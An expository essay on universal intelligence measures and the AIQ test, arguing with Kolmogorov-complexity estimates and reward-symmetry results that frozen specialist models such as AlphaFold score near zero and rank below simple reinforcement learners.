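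The whole family of environments thus weighs about as much as the part its members share, provided that a program can extract that part from each member. Every protein test of the kind described needs code that sends a chain and grades the returned coordinates. If that code takes 1,000 bits, all such tests together weigh about 10^(−301), up to the fixed factor, whichever proteins they contain. AlphaFold's share of that weight is only a small part, because the "structures" stored in most of these tests are arbitrary shapes that no real chain would form.

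The same reasoning applies to input formats. There are about 2^92 ways to give each of the 20 amino acids and an end marker a different five-bit code from the 32 available, and each way creates a separate environment. Most of these environments take about 92 bits more to describe than the one that uses a simple alphabetical code, so all 2^92 together have roughly the same weight as the alphabetical one. AlphaFold's wrapper can read only the format it was built for.

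### Can a specialist handle simple versions of its domain?

Each domain has much simpler relatives. The best known for weather is the Lorenz system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a stripped-down model of a fluid heated from below. It has three quantities, and their rates of change are:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Like real weather, the system is chaotic, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different futures. The loop that moves it forward takes fewer than 70 characters in C. With code to report the three numbers and grade a forecast of them, the environment might take 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. It would then receive about 10^(23,600) times as much weight as the smooth planet.

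AIFS ENS can't gain from this weight, because it takes 37 million numbers describing an atmosphere as input and the Lorenz environment sends three. The wrapper would treat them as unfamiliar input and send its default response. A different wrapper could copy the three numbers into the cells of a map, but the model wasn't trained on such maps, and nothing in the Lorenz equations corresponds to the winds and temperatures it learned to predict. The smooth planet is closer to the model's training data because its maps have the right format. AIFS ENS might forecast some of the planet's storms correctly, but its forecasts would probably also include the effects of mountains and oceans that aren't there.

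In the most common lattice model of protein folding, a protein is a string of beads on a square grid, and each bead either repels or attracts water. The best fold puts the most pairs of water-repelling beads next to each other, not counting pairs already adjacent in the chain. An environment could send a random string of beads, read the agent's fold as a series of moves (up, down, left or right), and reward the agent according to how close its fold comes to the best one.

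The program can find the best fold by trying every shape. A chain of 20 beads has about 335 million shapes on the grid, which a laptop can check. A chain of 100 beads has far too many for any computer to check, yet the program is the same except for one number. If the program takes 400 characters of C, it is about 3,200 bits long, and the environment has a weight of about 10^(−960) for either chain.

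AlphaFold's knowledge is of no use here. The wrapper would send three-dimensional coordinates to an environment that expects moves on a grid, so any reward would be accidental. A translator wouldn't help, because AlphaFold predicts how real amino acid chains fold, and they don't bend at right angles on a flat grid.

AlphaFold would very likely do well in one simpler, related environment. Chains made mostly of alanine and leucine tend to coil into a helix, in which each amino acid sits 1.5 Å further along and 100 degrees further around than the one before, so a program can calculate the shape from a short formula instead of storing it. The environment's program, again perhaps 3,200 bits long, would send random chains of these two amino acids and grade the answers against the ideal helix. A trivial program that always answered with a helix would also do well, so a high score wouldn't reflect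 anything that makes AlphaFold remarkable.

### Do environments under 100 bits decide the score?

All this seems to support the claim in Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. The paper doesn't prove the claim, though, and the tiny weight of each complex environment doesn't prove it either, because there are so many of these environments that their weights could add up.

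The total weight of all objects is at most 1, because no valid program is the beginning of another. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) explains that many strings of bits therefore need programs longer than themselves. There are 2^n strings of length n. If each had a program of n bits, each would weigh 2^(−n), so the strings of any one length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

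The extra bits are there because a program has to indicate where it ends. Chaitin proved that most strings of length n need about n + K(n) bits, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. All 2^n strings together then weigh about

**2^n × 2^(−(n + K(n))) = 2^(−K(n))**

For any string, there is an environment that rewards the agent for guessing each bit in turn, and this environment is as complex as the string, plus a constant. Complex environments therefore have at least about as much total weight as complex strings. They can't have much more, because a machine that runs a program and then prints the program's length turns every n-bit program into a program for the number n. The total weight of environments of complexity n is therefore 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

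The total weight of all environments of complexity n is vastly larger than the weight of any one of them, because K(n) grows very slowly. A typical number near one million takes about 20 bits to write and a few more to mark where it ends, so under 30 in all. A single environment with a complexity of a million bits weighs about 10^(−301,000), but all the environments of that complexity together weigh about a billionth. The same holds for a million and one bits, a million and two, and so on.

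Chaitin also proved that, for any computable series of positive numbers with a finite sum, the weights 2^(−K(n)) never fall below some fixed fraction of the series' terms. This shows how slowly the combined weight shrinks. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) gives the same bound in terms of series, and *Kolmogorov Complexity and Solovay Functions* (2009) notes that the converse also holds, so a computable function f is an upper bound on K, up to a constant, exactly when the sum of 2^(−f(n)) is finite.

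One suitable series has the terms 1/(n (ln n)²). Its terms beyond N sum to about 1/ln N, which is 0.22 for N = 100 and 0.07 for N = 1,000,000. Raising the cut-off from 100 bits to a million therefore lowers this guaranteed minimum only by about two-thirds. Other computable series shrink even more slowly, and the theorem applies to all of them. Every reference machine has some cut-off with only 1% of the weight above it, but no computable formula gives how fast the cut-off must rise as that remainder approaches zero.

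The fixed fraction in the theorem depends on the reference machine and can be tiny. Whether Alexander's claim is true also depends on the machine, and he doesn't name one. The claim would be true on a machine designed to give a few favored environments very short programs and leave almost no weight for the rest. With C as the reference language it would be false, since no C program that does anything fits in 100 bits.

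### How long are randomly sampled environments?

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) provides measurements for one particular machine. It introduces a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which runs agents on randomly generated programs and averages the rewards. Short programs are generated more often, so the rewards can be averaged without explicit weights. Several programs can produce the same environment, but another of Chaitin's theorems shows that counting all of them instead of only the shortest changes the environment's weight by at most a fixed factor on his kind of universal computer.

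Legg and Veness generated programs in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions, to which they added one that writes a random symbol. After discarding programs that ran too long or lacked an instruction to read or to write, they had 200,000. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. If the nine instructions and the end marker are equally likely, each symbol carries about 3.3 bits, so Alexander's 100 bits correspond to about 30 symbols. Most of the sampled programs are probably shorter than that, so Alexander is roughly right for this machine.

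The environments near the line are still complex by ordinary standards. Legg and Veness looked through a variety of programs and found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but by 30 symbols many seemed "quite incomprehensible".

They also used a method that takes more samples from groups of programs that are common and on which an agent's results vary widely. When they tested a learning agent called HLQ, the method cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%, and sampled more programs with 20 to 40 symbols instead. The short programs were common, but the agent's results on them varied less, so sampling more of them did less to make its score precise.

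In BF, every symbol has the same chance of being the last, so the number of sampled programs falls exponentially with length. This is much faster than Chaitin's theorem allows for the ideal measure. Chaitin's universal computer can read a short instruction meaning "a million bits of data follow", which makes long programs far more likely. BF has no such instruction, so AIQ gives complex environments less weight than the definition does.

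A scientific domain therefore has no realistic chance of appearing in the test. A program has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each symbol, so it reaches 1,000 symbols about once in 10^46 attempts, and Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for most of their agents. They also discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps per round, so they would discard a protein simulator even if one were sampled.

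### Does the combined weight help a specialist?

The heavy tail of complex environments doesn't by itself make agents' scores differ. In the environments that reward guessing the bits of a stored string, every agent guesses half the bits correctly when averaged over all strings of a given length. This is true of AlphaFold, AIXI and an agent that guesses at random. These environments can therefore carry a large share of the total weight and still add about the same amount to every score.

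Complex environments affect the ranking when they share a pattern that an agent can use. A million random mazes may each take thousands of bits to describe, but an agent that can search will do well in all of them. By Chaitin's theorem on pairs, the whole family receives about as much weight as the short program that generates mazes. Alexander's claim is more plausible when restated to mean that simple *patterns* matter most, even when the environments containing them are complex.

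AlphaFold predicts how chains built from 20 particular amino acids fold, and this ability helps only in environments that contain facts about such folding. The one-protein test contains very few of these facts, and its program already takes about 4,100 bits. Adding more proteins tests more of AlphaFold's ability, but each additional structure stored in the program lowers the test's weight further.

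## What does a specialist score when it ignores rewards?

The weight of the protein environments limits how much AlphaFold's knowledge of proteins can add to its score. It doesn't limit the total score, because some environments give every agent reward regardless of what it does. On the original scale from 0 to 1, a specialist whose specialty adds almost nothing to its score could still score 0.1 or 0.5.

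### The baseline score

Leike and Hutter call the environment that always rewards the agent "heaven" and the one that never does "hell". Both have very short programs, so they can have a lot of weight in the measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out that environments with constant rewards are highly probable on many reference machines, although they are useless for telling agents apart. Other simple environments, such as the Two Coins Game, reward an agent some of the time even if it never changes its guess. An agent's *baseline score* is what it gets from all these environments without exploiting anything about them.

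Suppose there were only four environments, and the weights for the first three were made up. AlphaFold's wrapper sends the same default guess whenever the input isn't a protein.

| Environment | Weight | Reward if the default is "one head" | Reward if the default is "two heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never pays | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two Coins Game, fair coins | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
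| One small protein | 10^(−1,200) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

AlphaFold scores about 0.105 with the first default and 0.1025 with the second. Its knowledge of proteins first affects the score at around the 1,200th decimal place, while the choice of default changes the third.

A real wrapper separates the baseline from the domain less cleanly. Some simple environments will happen to send a string that ends with the end marker, and the wrapper will reply with the coordinates of a meaningless protein instead of the default. There is no reason to expect these coordinates to earn more reward than the default, but they can raise or lower the score by far more than the protein environments do.

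Legg and Hutter's claim that Deep Blue gets little reward outside chess can't be true in the environment that always gives reward, and they make the same point about an agent that acts at random. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that, outside chess, Deep Blue does no better than a default.

A specialist isn't near the bottom of the scale either. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The lowest score belongs to what they call AIXI's twin sister, which makes the same calculations as AIXI but picks the actions with the least expected reward. They consider it natural to choose weights that give a random agent a score of 1/2. With those weights, a specialist that earns "almost no credit" scores about 1/2.

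### Pairing each environment with its opposite

A stronger result holds if environments can give negative rewards as well as positive ones. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extended the measure to rewards between −1 and 1. Every environment then has a *twin* (they call it the dual) that returns the same observations for the same actions but reverses the sign of every reward. The twin of the Two Coins Game gives the player a negative reward for each correct guess. The twin of the environment that always gives a positive reward always gives a negative one, and the environment that always gives zero reward is its own twin.

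An environment's behavior may depend on the rewards it has already given. The twin therefore reverses the rewards in the history, runs the original environment on that altered history, and reverses the new reward.

On the original scale, not every environment has such a twin. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r would turn an environment that never gives a reward into one that gives 1 every round forever, so its total reward would exceed the limit.

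Frozen AlphaFold has no input for rewards, so its wrapper passes on only the observations. If each environment has the same weight as its twin, AlphaFold's score follows in six steps:

1. In the first round, an environment and its twin send the same observations with the same probabilities. AlphaFold ignores the reward, so it responds in the same way to both.
2. Both environments then receive the same action and send the same next observation, but with opposite rewards. AlphaFold again responds in the same way, and this continues in every later round.
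3. Every sequence of observations and actions is therefore equally likely in both environments. If it earns a total of R in one, it earns −R in the other.
4. AlphaFold's expected reward is V in the original and −V in the twin. With equal weights w, the pair contributes wV − wV = 0.
5. If an environment is its own twin, V must equal −V, so V is 0.
6. Every environment either belongs to one pair or is its own twin, so the whole sum is 0.

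(The sum has infinitely many terms, but the weights have a finite total, so adding the terms in pairs doesn't change the result.)

AlphaFold's own domain cancels too:

| Environment | Reward in the original | Reward in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 1 | −1 |
| Two Coins Game, default "one head" | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 100 proteins | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The twin of the 100-protein environment penalizes accuracy. An agent that sent nonsense would lose very little reward there, but AlphaFold keeps sending accurate structures and loses reward for each one. Raising its average GDT_TS from 90 to 95 would increase its reward by 0.05 in the original environment and reduce it by 0.05 in the twin. The same is true of a weather model whose twin environment rewards large errors.

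The problem for AlphaFold is the reversed goal, not the negative rewards. Suppose a protein test instead penalized inaccuracy by subtracting 100 from each GDT_TS before dividing by 10,000. AlphaFold would score −0.1 in total and an agent with an average GDT_TS of 5 would score −0.95, so accuracy would still be the best policy. More generally, Alexander and Hutter point out that an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment wouldn't change its behavior if every reward fell by 1, provided it can't quit, but usually would if every reward changed sign.

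### What the theorem requires

For any agent π, Alexander and Hutter define a dual agent that acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments of the same size, and punishments for rewards. They prove that the dual's score is the negative of π's score. If π ignores rewards, it is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero. This agrees with the six steps above.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, each agent's expected total reward in each environment must exist and lie between −1 and 1. This excludes, for example, an environment that alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 forever, since its running total never converges. If an environment meets the condition, so does its twin, so the exclusion never removes only one of a pair.

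The second condition is that the reference machine must give every environment the same Kolmogorov complexity as its twin. Nothing ensures that most programming languages satisfy this exactly. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a reference machine so that it does, given a suitable way of encoding histories as bits. They add one bit to the start of every program. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the rest of the program normally, and if it is 1, the machine runs the rest with the rewards reversed. Changing the first bit therefore turns any program for an environment into an equally long program for its twin.

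A system can learn while ignoring rewards. If AIFS ENS kept training on each day's new weather map, it would learn from observations, not from rewards, so it would still score exactly zero, however much its forecasts improved.

Some agents that read rewards also score zero. For example, an agent might repeat any guess that produces a nonzero reward, whether positive or negative. It would behave identically in an environment and its twin, so its gains and losses would cancel. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls all such agents *self-dual* and argues that a measure of intelligence can reasonably give zero to agents that ignore rewards.

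They also prove that if a weighted measure gives zero to every self-dual agent, it must have the full symmetry of the 2021 theorem. To see why, take any agent and its dual, and imagine a third agent that flips a coin at the start and acts as one of them throughout. The third agent's score is the average of the other two. It is self-dual, because swapping rewards and punishments only swaps heads and tails. The measure therefore gives it zero, so the other two scores must be negatives of each other.

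### AlphaFold's expected AIQ is zero

AIQ, the practical test that samples random programs, has the same symmetry built in. Legg and Veness use the first bit of each program to decide whether to flip the sign of its rewards, which range from −100 to 100. The rest of the program receives the agent's actions but not its past rewards, so changing the first bit flips the sign of every reward and leaves the environment otherwise the same.

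Legg and Veness also run each sampled program twice, once with the bit off and once with it on, to reduce noise. For an agent that ignores rewards, the scores from the two runs cancel exactly if neither the agent nor the program has any randomness. Otherwise they cancel on average.

AlphaFold's expected AIQ is zero with any wrapper that discards rewards. Legg and Veness measured an AIQ of zero for their agent that acts at random, so the test would rank the two equally. A protein environment in the sample wouldn't help AlphaFold, because the test would also run it with the rewards negated, and the two scores would cancel.

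Legg and Veness took the idea of a zero baseline from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. If all rewards are positive, even a random agent collects more in a longer test, so a rising total isn't evidence of learning. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore proposed using only *balanced* environments, in which rewards run from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected total is zero. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) explains that this excludes both hostile and benevolent environments, and suggests a reference machine that generates only balanced ones.

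When every test is balanced, a random agent scores zero whatever the weights are, but AlphaFold might not. A protein test could reward structures that are better than random and penalize those that are worse. The test would be balanced, yet AlphaFold would earn a positive reward. That gain would disappear only if the measure also included the same test with its rewards reversed, at equal weight.

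### When does the cancellation fail?

If an environment has weight w and its twin has weight w′, an agent that ignores rewards gets (w − w′)V from the pair. If the twin's shortest program is one bit longer, w′ is half of w, and the twin cancels half of the original environment's contribution. If it is ten bits longer, the twin cancels less than a thousandth.

The difference between w and w′ can come from trivial features of a programming language. In C, a minus sign adds one character, or eight bits, which would reduce the twin's weight by a factor of 256. But if a program computes an error e between 0 and 1, it can reward accuracy with `1-e` or penalize it with `e-1`, which have the same length.

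With unequal weights, AlphaFold again has a baseline that depends on its default response and on the reference machine. Alexander and Hutter note that one can choose a machine that gives most of the weight to a simple environment that rewards every agent, so that every agent scores above zero. They also describe, as an exercise, machines on which renaming the actions leaves every environment's complexity unchanged. On such a machine, AlphaFold's baseline would be the same whichever fixed symbol the wrapper used as its default.

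The exact zero and the tie with a random agent therefore depend on the symmetry. The domain term is small either way, because the protein environments have little weight.

The cancellation also fails if the wrapper reads the rewards. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that makes it send nonsense after any negative reward for a structure. In the original 100-protein environment, AlphaFold still earns 0.9. In the twin, it loses 0.009 on the first protein and then sends nonsense for the rest. If nonsense has a GDT_TS of 5, it loses about 0.05 on the other 99 proteins. Its total over the pair is about 0.84 instead of zero.

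That would be a large improvement within the pair, but it would barely change the overall score because the pair has so little weight. The same kind of rule would raise the score far more in simple environments. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins and halving prizes, a player could guess "one head" until the first nonzero reward, then switch permanently to "two heads" if that reward was negative. The player's expected reward would be 1/2 in the original game and −5/12 in the twin, for a total of 1/12. If the rule covered all inputs, nearly all of the wrapped model's gain would come from games like this rather than from AlphaFold.

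Training that continues during the test can have a similar effect if it uses the rewards. The theorem then no longer fixes the score at zero, but the score isn't guaranteed to be positive. A training procedure that treated rewards as losses would push it below zero. A slow procedure would gain little, because a model adjusted in small steps could still be sending accurate structures when the twin environment ended, whereas the simple rule above switches after one protein.

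### Is it fair to penalize a model that can't be told its goal?

Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but rejected the idea because it "limits each agent to just one goal". With rewards, a tester can give the same agent different goals. AlphaFold has a built-in goal, which its designers set during training and which nothing during the test can change. By contrast, a biochemist who learned that inaccurate structures now earned higher rewards could start supplying them immediately.

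On that reasoning, a score of zero is consistent with the definition. But Legg and Hutter also mention a difficulty from research on animals. When a tester communicates only through rewards, the results need careful interpretation because they don't separate the ability to solve a task from the ability to work out what the task is. AlphaFold is excellent at solving its task but can't work out what a task is from rewards, so it gets the same zero as a random agent, which can do neither.

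Stating the goal in language instead of through rewards wouldn't help AlphaFold. If an environment began with the message "accurate structures earn points" or "inaccurate structures earn points", AlphaFold would ignore the message too, because it has no input for a goal of any kind.

A language model that follows written instructions can still change its behavior in response to text, even if its parameters are frozen. If its wrapper withheld the rewards, it would score exactly zero on a symmetric machine, even if it followed every instruction perfectly. For each environment where following the instructions earns reward, a twin sends the same instructions and reverses the rewards, so the model loses as much in one as it gains in the other. That zero would misrepresent the model's flexibility. The wrapper could fix this by including the rewards in the text.

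Giving reversed goals equal weight is also debatable. Alexander and Hutter defend the symmetry by pointing out that treating positive numbers as good is only a convention, and that reinforcement learning would be just as valid with the opposite one. They call the symmetry natural and reasonable but don't insist that it is an absolute law. Their argument makes sense for a measure that assumes nothing about which goals an agent will face. But a laboratory choosing a structure predictor knows its goal, and has no reason to care how AlphaFold would perform if errors were rewarded.

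Alexander and Hutter also consider ignoring the sign of the final score. They compare this to a true-false test, where getting every answer wrong is as hard as getting every answer right. This wouldn't help AlphaFold, whose final score is zero. One could instead drop the sign of the score in each environment before adding the scores up, so that AlphaFold got 0.9 from both the protein environment and its twin. But then every agent, including one that does nothing, would also get full marks in the environment that always gives a positive reward and in the one that always gives a negative reward.

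## Would a weak generalist outscore a superhuman specialist?

Legg and Hutter think so. They imagine a very basic learner and rank it above Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The learner keeps a table of the observations it has seen, the actions it tried in response and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best average reward so far, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

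Their argument has four steps:

1. Chess is complex, so it has little weight, and even superb play adds little to Deep Blue's score.
2. Deep Blue earns little in every other environment because it only plays chess.
3. The table learner earns more than a random agent in almost every environment, because it can use at least some of the structure there.
4. Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities in some of the most basic environments, so the table learner outscores Deep Blue too.

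Legg and Hutter do not prove any of this. They call the table learner's advantage over random play "immediately clear" and consider its ranking above Deep Blue reasonable for a measure of general intelligence.

Chess very likely has a low weight, since any program for the game must include the rules and an opponent. But a long chess program doesn't prove this, because a shorter one might exist.

Whether Deep Blue fails outside chess depends on its wrapper's default response, and the same is true of AlphaFold. But agents trained to play games do miss very simple regularities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on easier versions of the video games they had learned. The agents could fail to cross a road with no cars on it, or to catch the ball in Pong against a weaker opponent.

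The table learner doesn't always beat random play. Legg and Hutter's paper describes a game with two actions, up and down, that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The available reward halves every round. They point out that the table learner can't learn this rule, because its table doesn't record its previous action. It does worse than chance. If it acts at random until it gets a reward, it credits that reward to the action it just switched to, then mostly repeats that action and gets nothing. On average it collects about 36% of the available reward, while a random agent collects 50% because it changes its action half the time.

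The learner still does worse than the random agent when we add the game's twin, in which every change costs money. It loses about 51% in the twin and ends up 15 points down over the two games, while the random agent breaks even.

One bad game doesn't refute a claim about almost all environments. It does show that the claim needs a proof or a measurement.

### How simple would the specialist's domain have to be?

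A little algebra makes the step from random play to Deep Blue easier to check. Suppose a specialist gets the maximum score in a domain with a total weight of 2^(−k), where the learner scores zero. Suppose also that the learner scores δ more than the specialist in one simple environment of m bits, and that their total weighted scores across all other environments are equal.

The domain puts the specialist ahead by 2^(−k), and the simple environment puts the learner ahead by δ × 2^(−m). The specialist therefore wins only if

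**2^(−k) > δ × 2^(−m)**

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

**k < m + log₂(1/δ)**

If a learner is 10 percentage points better than a perfect specialist at one 20-bit game (m = 20, δ = 0.1), the specialist loses unless its whole domain fits into 20 + 3.3, or about 23 bits. Shrinking the learner's advantage hardly helps the specialist, because each halving of δ raises this limit by only one bit. The limit is 30 bits for an advantage of one in a thousand and 40 bits for one in a million.

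In BF, the minimal language that AIQ uses, 20 bits is enough for five instructions and the end marker, and 23 bits allows a sixth instruction. Only 9⁶ = 531,441 programs have six instructions, and almost certainly none of them folds proteins.

In C, every program is longer, including the simple one. Take a game with two buttons, one of which pays. If that needs 60 characters, or 480 bits, a learner with an advantage of 0.1 sets the limit at 483 bits. The estimates of program length from the earlier section are all far above this. The table turns the condition around and gives the largest advantage the learner could have in the two-button game without overtaking the specialist. (The figure for chess assumes 1,000 characters for the rules and a simple opponent.)

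| Specialist's domain | Rough program length | Learner's largest losing advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All protein tests, if they share 1,000 bits of code | 1,000 bits | 10^(−157) |
| One protein of 50 amino acids | 4,100 bits | 10^(−1,090) |
| Chess | 8,000 bits | 10^(−2,260) |
| Simulated weather on a smooth planet | 80,000 bits | 10^(−23,900) |

Shorter programs may exist for all of these domains, so the table doesn't prove that the specialists lose. But a specialist could win only if its domain had a program barely longer than the one for the two-button game.

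The weak point in this derivation is the assumption that the two agents score equally everywhere else. The learner could score lower than the specialist in games like the one that rewards changing actions. The specialist's default action could also happen to be the rewarded one. Suppose the wrapper always presses the left button. The specialist then collects all the reward in the version of the game where the left button is rewarded, and none in the version where the right button is. If the rewards halve every round, the table learner collects about 65% of the total in both versions, because it usually needs a round or two to find the rewarded button and then presses the other one 5% of the time.

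With equal weights, the learner wins by 1.3 to 1 over the two versions. But if the left-button version's program is one bit shorter than the other's, that version has twice the weight, and the specialist wins by 2 to 1.95. A shorter program helps the specialist less when the prize shrinks more slowly. If the prize shrinks by 1% a round instead of 50%, the learner collects 94% of it in each version. The specialist would then tie only if the left-button version had about 16 times the weight of the other, which requires a program about four bits shorter.

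Such a win would not reflect skill at proteins or chess, since any program that always pressed the left button would beat the learner by the same amount. On a symmetric machine, where every environment has the same weight as its twin, the luck cancels out and a specialist that ignores rewards scores zero. The learner then wins if it scores above zero. Legg and Veness measured this with AIQ.

### How do simple learners score on AIQ?

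Legg and Veness tested six agents on randomly sampled BF programs. They allowed five symbols, so an agent had five possible actions in each round. From least to most sophisticated, the agents were:

- **Random**, which picks every action at random.
- **Freq**, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores all observations. It usually takes the best action so far and tries a random one in a fixed share of rounds.
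- **Q(0)**, a basic form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to in each situation.
- **Q(λ)**, which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- **HLQ(λ)**, which adjusts its own learning rate.
- **MC-AIXI**, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a predictive model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

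Each learner was tuned and then run on 10,000 sampled programs, or fewer for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation. Unlike Υ, the test gave later rewards the same weight as early ones, so an agent with time to learn could make up for early mistakes.

In runs of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the order listed, from zero for Random to the highest score for MC-AIXI. Freq can't distinguish between observations, which makes it even simpler than Legg and Hutter's learner, but it still beat random play on average. This result provides the evidence their argument lacked, at least for one small reference machine.

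Every learner scored lower in shorter runs. The ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose complex model was slow to learn. Legg and Veness tried and failed to modify it to do as well on short runs. A similar problem affects another of Legg and Hutter's rankings. They argue that a learner whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards should outscore the basic one, because it can adapt to any regularity that the basic learner can. But with five symbols for each, the basic table has 25 entries and the larger one has 5⁶ = 15,625. The larger table takes far longer to fill, and in many environments the reward will have run out before then.

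Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. The ranking was the same with five symbols. The simpler agents' best scores were within 1.4 points of the originals, on a scale from −100 to 100. MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower than the original at 100,000 rounds and 3.5 points higher at 1,000, probably because Legg and Veness hadn't published its exact settings.

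In the charts from Vadinský's replication, all five learners, including Freq, average between 25 and 60, well above zero. Even poorly configured learners do well. Across 840 configurations of MC-AIXI, the average score at 100,000 rounds was 47.5, and the worst group averaged 26.8.

Suppose a specialist earned the full 100 points in its domain and broke even elsewhere. To match a learner with an AIQ of 25, its domain would have to make up a quarter of all sampled programs, which means a k of 2 bits. This limit is much stricter than the 23 bits above because the learner now gets credit for every environment it can exploit instead of just one. Frozen AlphaFold would do even worse, because its expected AIQ is zero.

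The ranking of the learners is less settled. Legg and Veness reported much the same results with 2, 10 and 20 symbols as with five, but Vadinský found that changing the number of symbols changed the ranking. Scores fell as the number of actions grew, especially for MC-AIXI, and only Freq largely kept its score. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been tuned too closely to five symbols. The published version of the study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on its reference machine and settings. Vadinský adds that the differences between agents are small, perhaps because the test isn't complex enough.

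Later papers tested deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on the rewards. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared two such methods with Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely in short runs, where the neural networks started lower. A large network therefore doesn't guarantee a higher AIQ than Q-learning with a table. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) tested a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

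Apart from the random baseline, all the agents in these studies learn from rewards during the test. None is a protein structure or weather model, so the ranking of AlphaFold below Freq follows from the theory, and nobody has reported measuring it. There are few other tests to consult. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), for years the only tests that used algorithmic information theory to generate and calibrate their questions were Hernández-Orallo's own C-test, which asks for the next items in a sequence, and interactive variants such as AIQ.

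### Why did humans do no better than Q-learning?

A test that ranks Freq above AlphaFold may not distinguish Freq from much more capable agents. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test to Q-learning and to 20 people from a university department (PhD students, researchers and teachers).

The test had seven environments of three to nine cells each. The player moved from cell to cell while two other characters, Good and Evil, each repeated the same fixed pattern of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The player could see both characters but had to find out which was which. Human players saw colored squares and neutral symbols, so that the characters' appearance wouldn't reveal which one was Evil. The full test took 350 moves, which the researchers estimated at four seconds each.

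Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a random player would average zero. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both did worse when the pattern of moves was more complex, but the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26, compared with −0.44 for Q-learning).

Q-learning had some help, because the researchers chose its two main settings from 400 combinations after testing each for 1,000 sessions in random environments of the same kind. Q-learning also began each environment with an empty table, while the people carried over whatever they had learned or wrongly assumed. The study had only 20 people, so it could also have missed a modest difference.

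Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent" and think the test isn't general enough. They mainly blame the way it selects environments. A universal distribution favors very simple patterns, and they argue that this prevents rich interaction, even in environments with high Kolmogorov complexity. They would prefer environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social ability. Legg and Veness suspect instead that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. The test also didn't sample programs from a universal language, so its result doesn't apply directly to Υ.

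On this test, an agent that ignored rewards would average zero, because Good and Evil are mirror images. AlphaFold would therefore trail Q-learning by about 0.26, while Q-learning and university researchers would be roughly level. The test easily detects whether an agent learns from rewards at all, but it's much less sensitive to the other abilities that most people would say separate humans from Q-learning.

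### Can a learner gain by calling AlphaFold?

AlphaFold scores low because of what it does outside its domain, so an obvious fix is the wrapper described earlier, which hands unfamiliar input to a learner. Suppose the table learner plays every round until it has read a complete amino acid sequence and its end marker. AlphaFold then takes over and sends a structure.

The combined agent would outscore AlphaFold alone by about as much as the learner does. But its score would be almost identical to the learner's, because success on the one-protein test would change only the digits from about the 1,200th decimal place onward.

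Adding AlphaFold may even lower the score slightly. One environment sends the same 50 amino acids and end marker as the protein test, but then starts the two-button game. Its program doesn't need to store or grade a structure, so it takes perhaps 1,000 bits instead of 4,100, which gives it about 10^933 times as much weight as the protein test. When the end marker arrives, the combined agent sends 600 digits of coordinates, which press the right button only by chance. If the prizes halve every round, nearly all the prize money is gone within the first ten presses. The combined agent would collect about 50% of it, while the learner on its own would collect about 65%.

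The loss appears around the 300th decimal place, which is negligible but still far larger than the gain from proteins. AIXI would face the same choice. After reading those 50 letters, it would assign far more probability to simple games that happen to start with them than to a protein test.

The programmer could instead let the learner decide when to use AlphaFold, by adding "call AlphaFold" to its list of actions. This lowers its score much more. In the two-button game, a learner that has found the right button presses it 95% of the time, because half of its random actions are also correct. With a third option that does nothing useful, only a third of its random actions are correct, so the figure falls to 93.3%. The learner's score drops this way in every simple game, while the ability to call AlphaFold almost never matters.

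The combined agent and the simple learner have practically the same universal intelligence, even though, for a biologist, the combined agent is as good as AlphaFold and the learner alone is useless.

### Are language models better generalists?

A language model could replace the table learner if the wrapper wrote each reward into the conversation. With that record in its input, the model could switch to the right button after the left button gave no reward. Researchers call this in-context learning.

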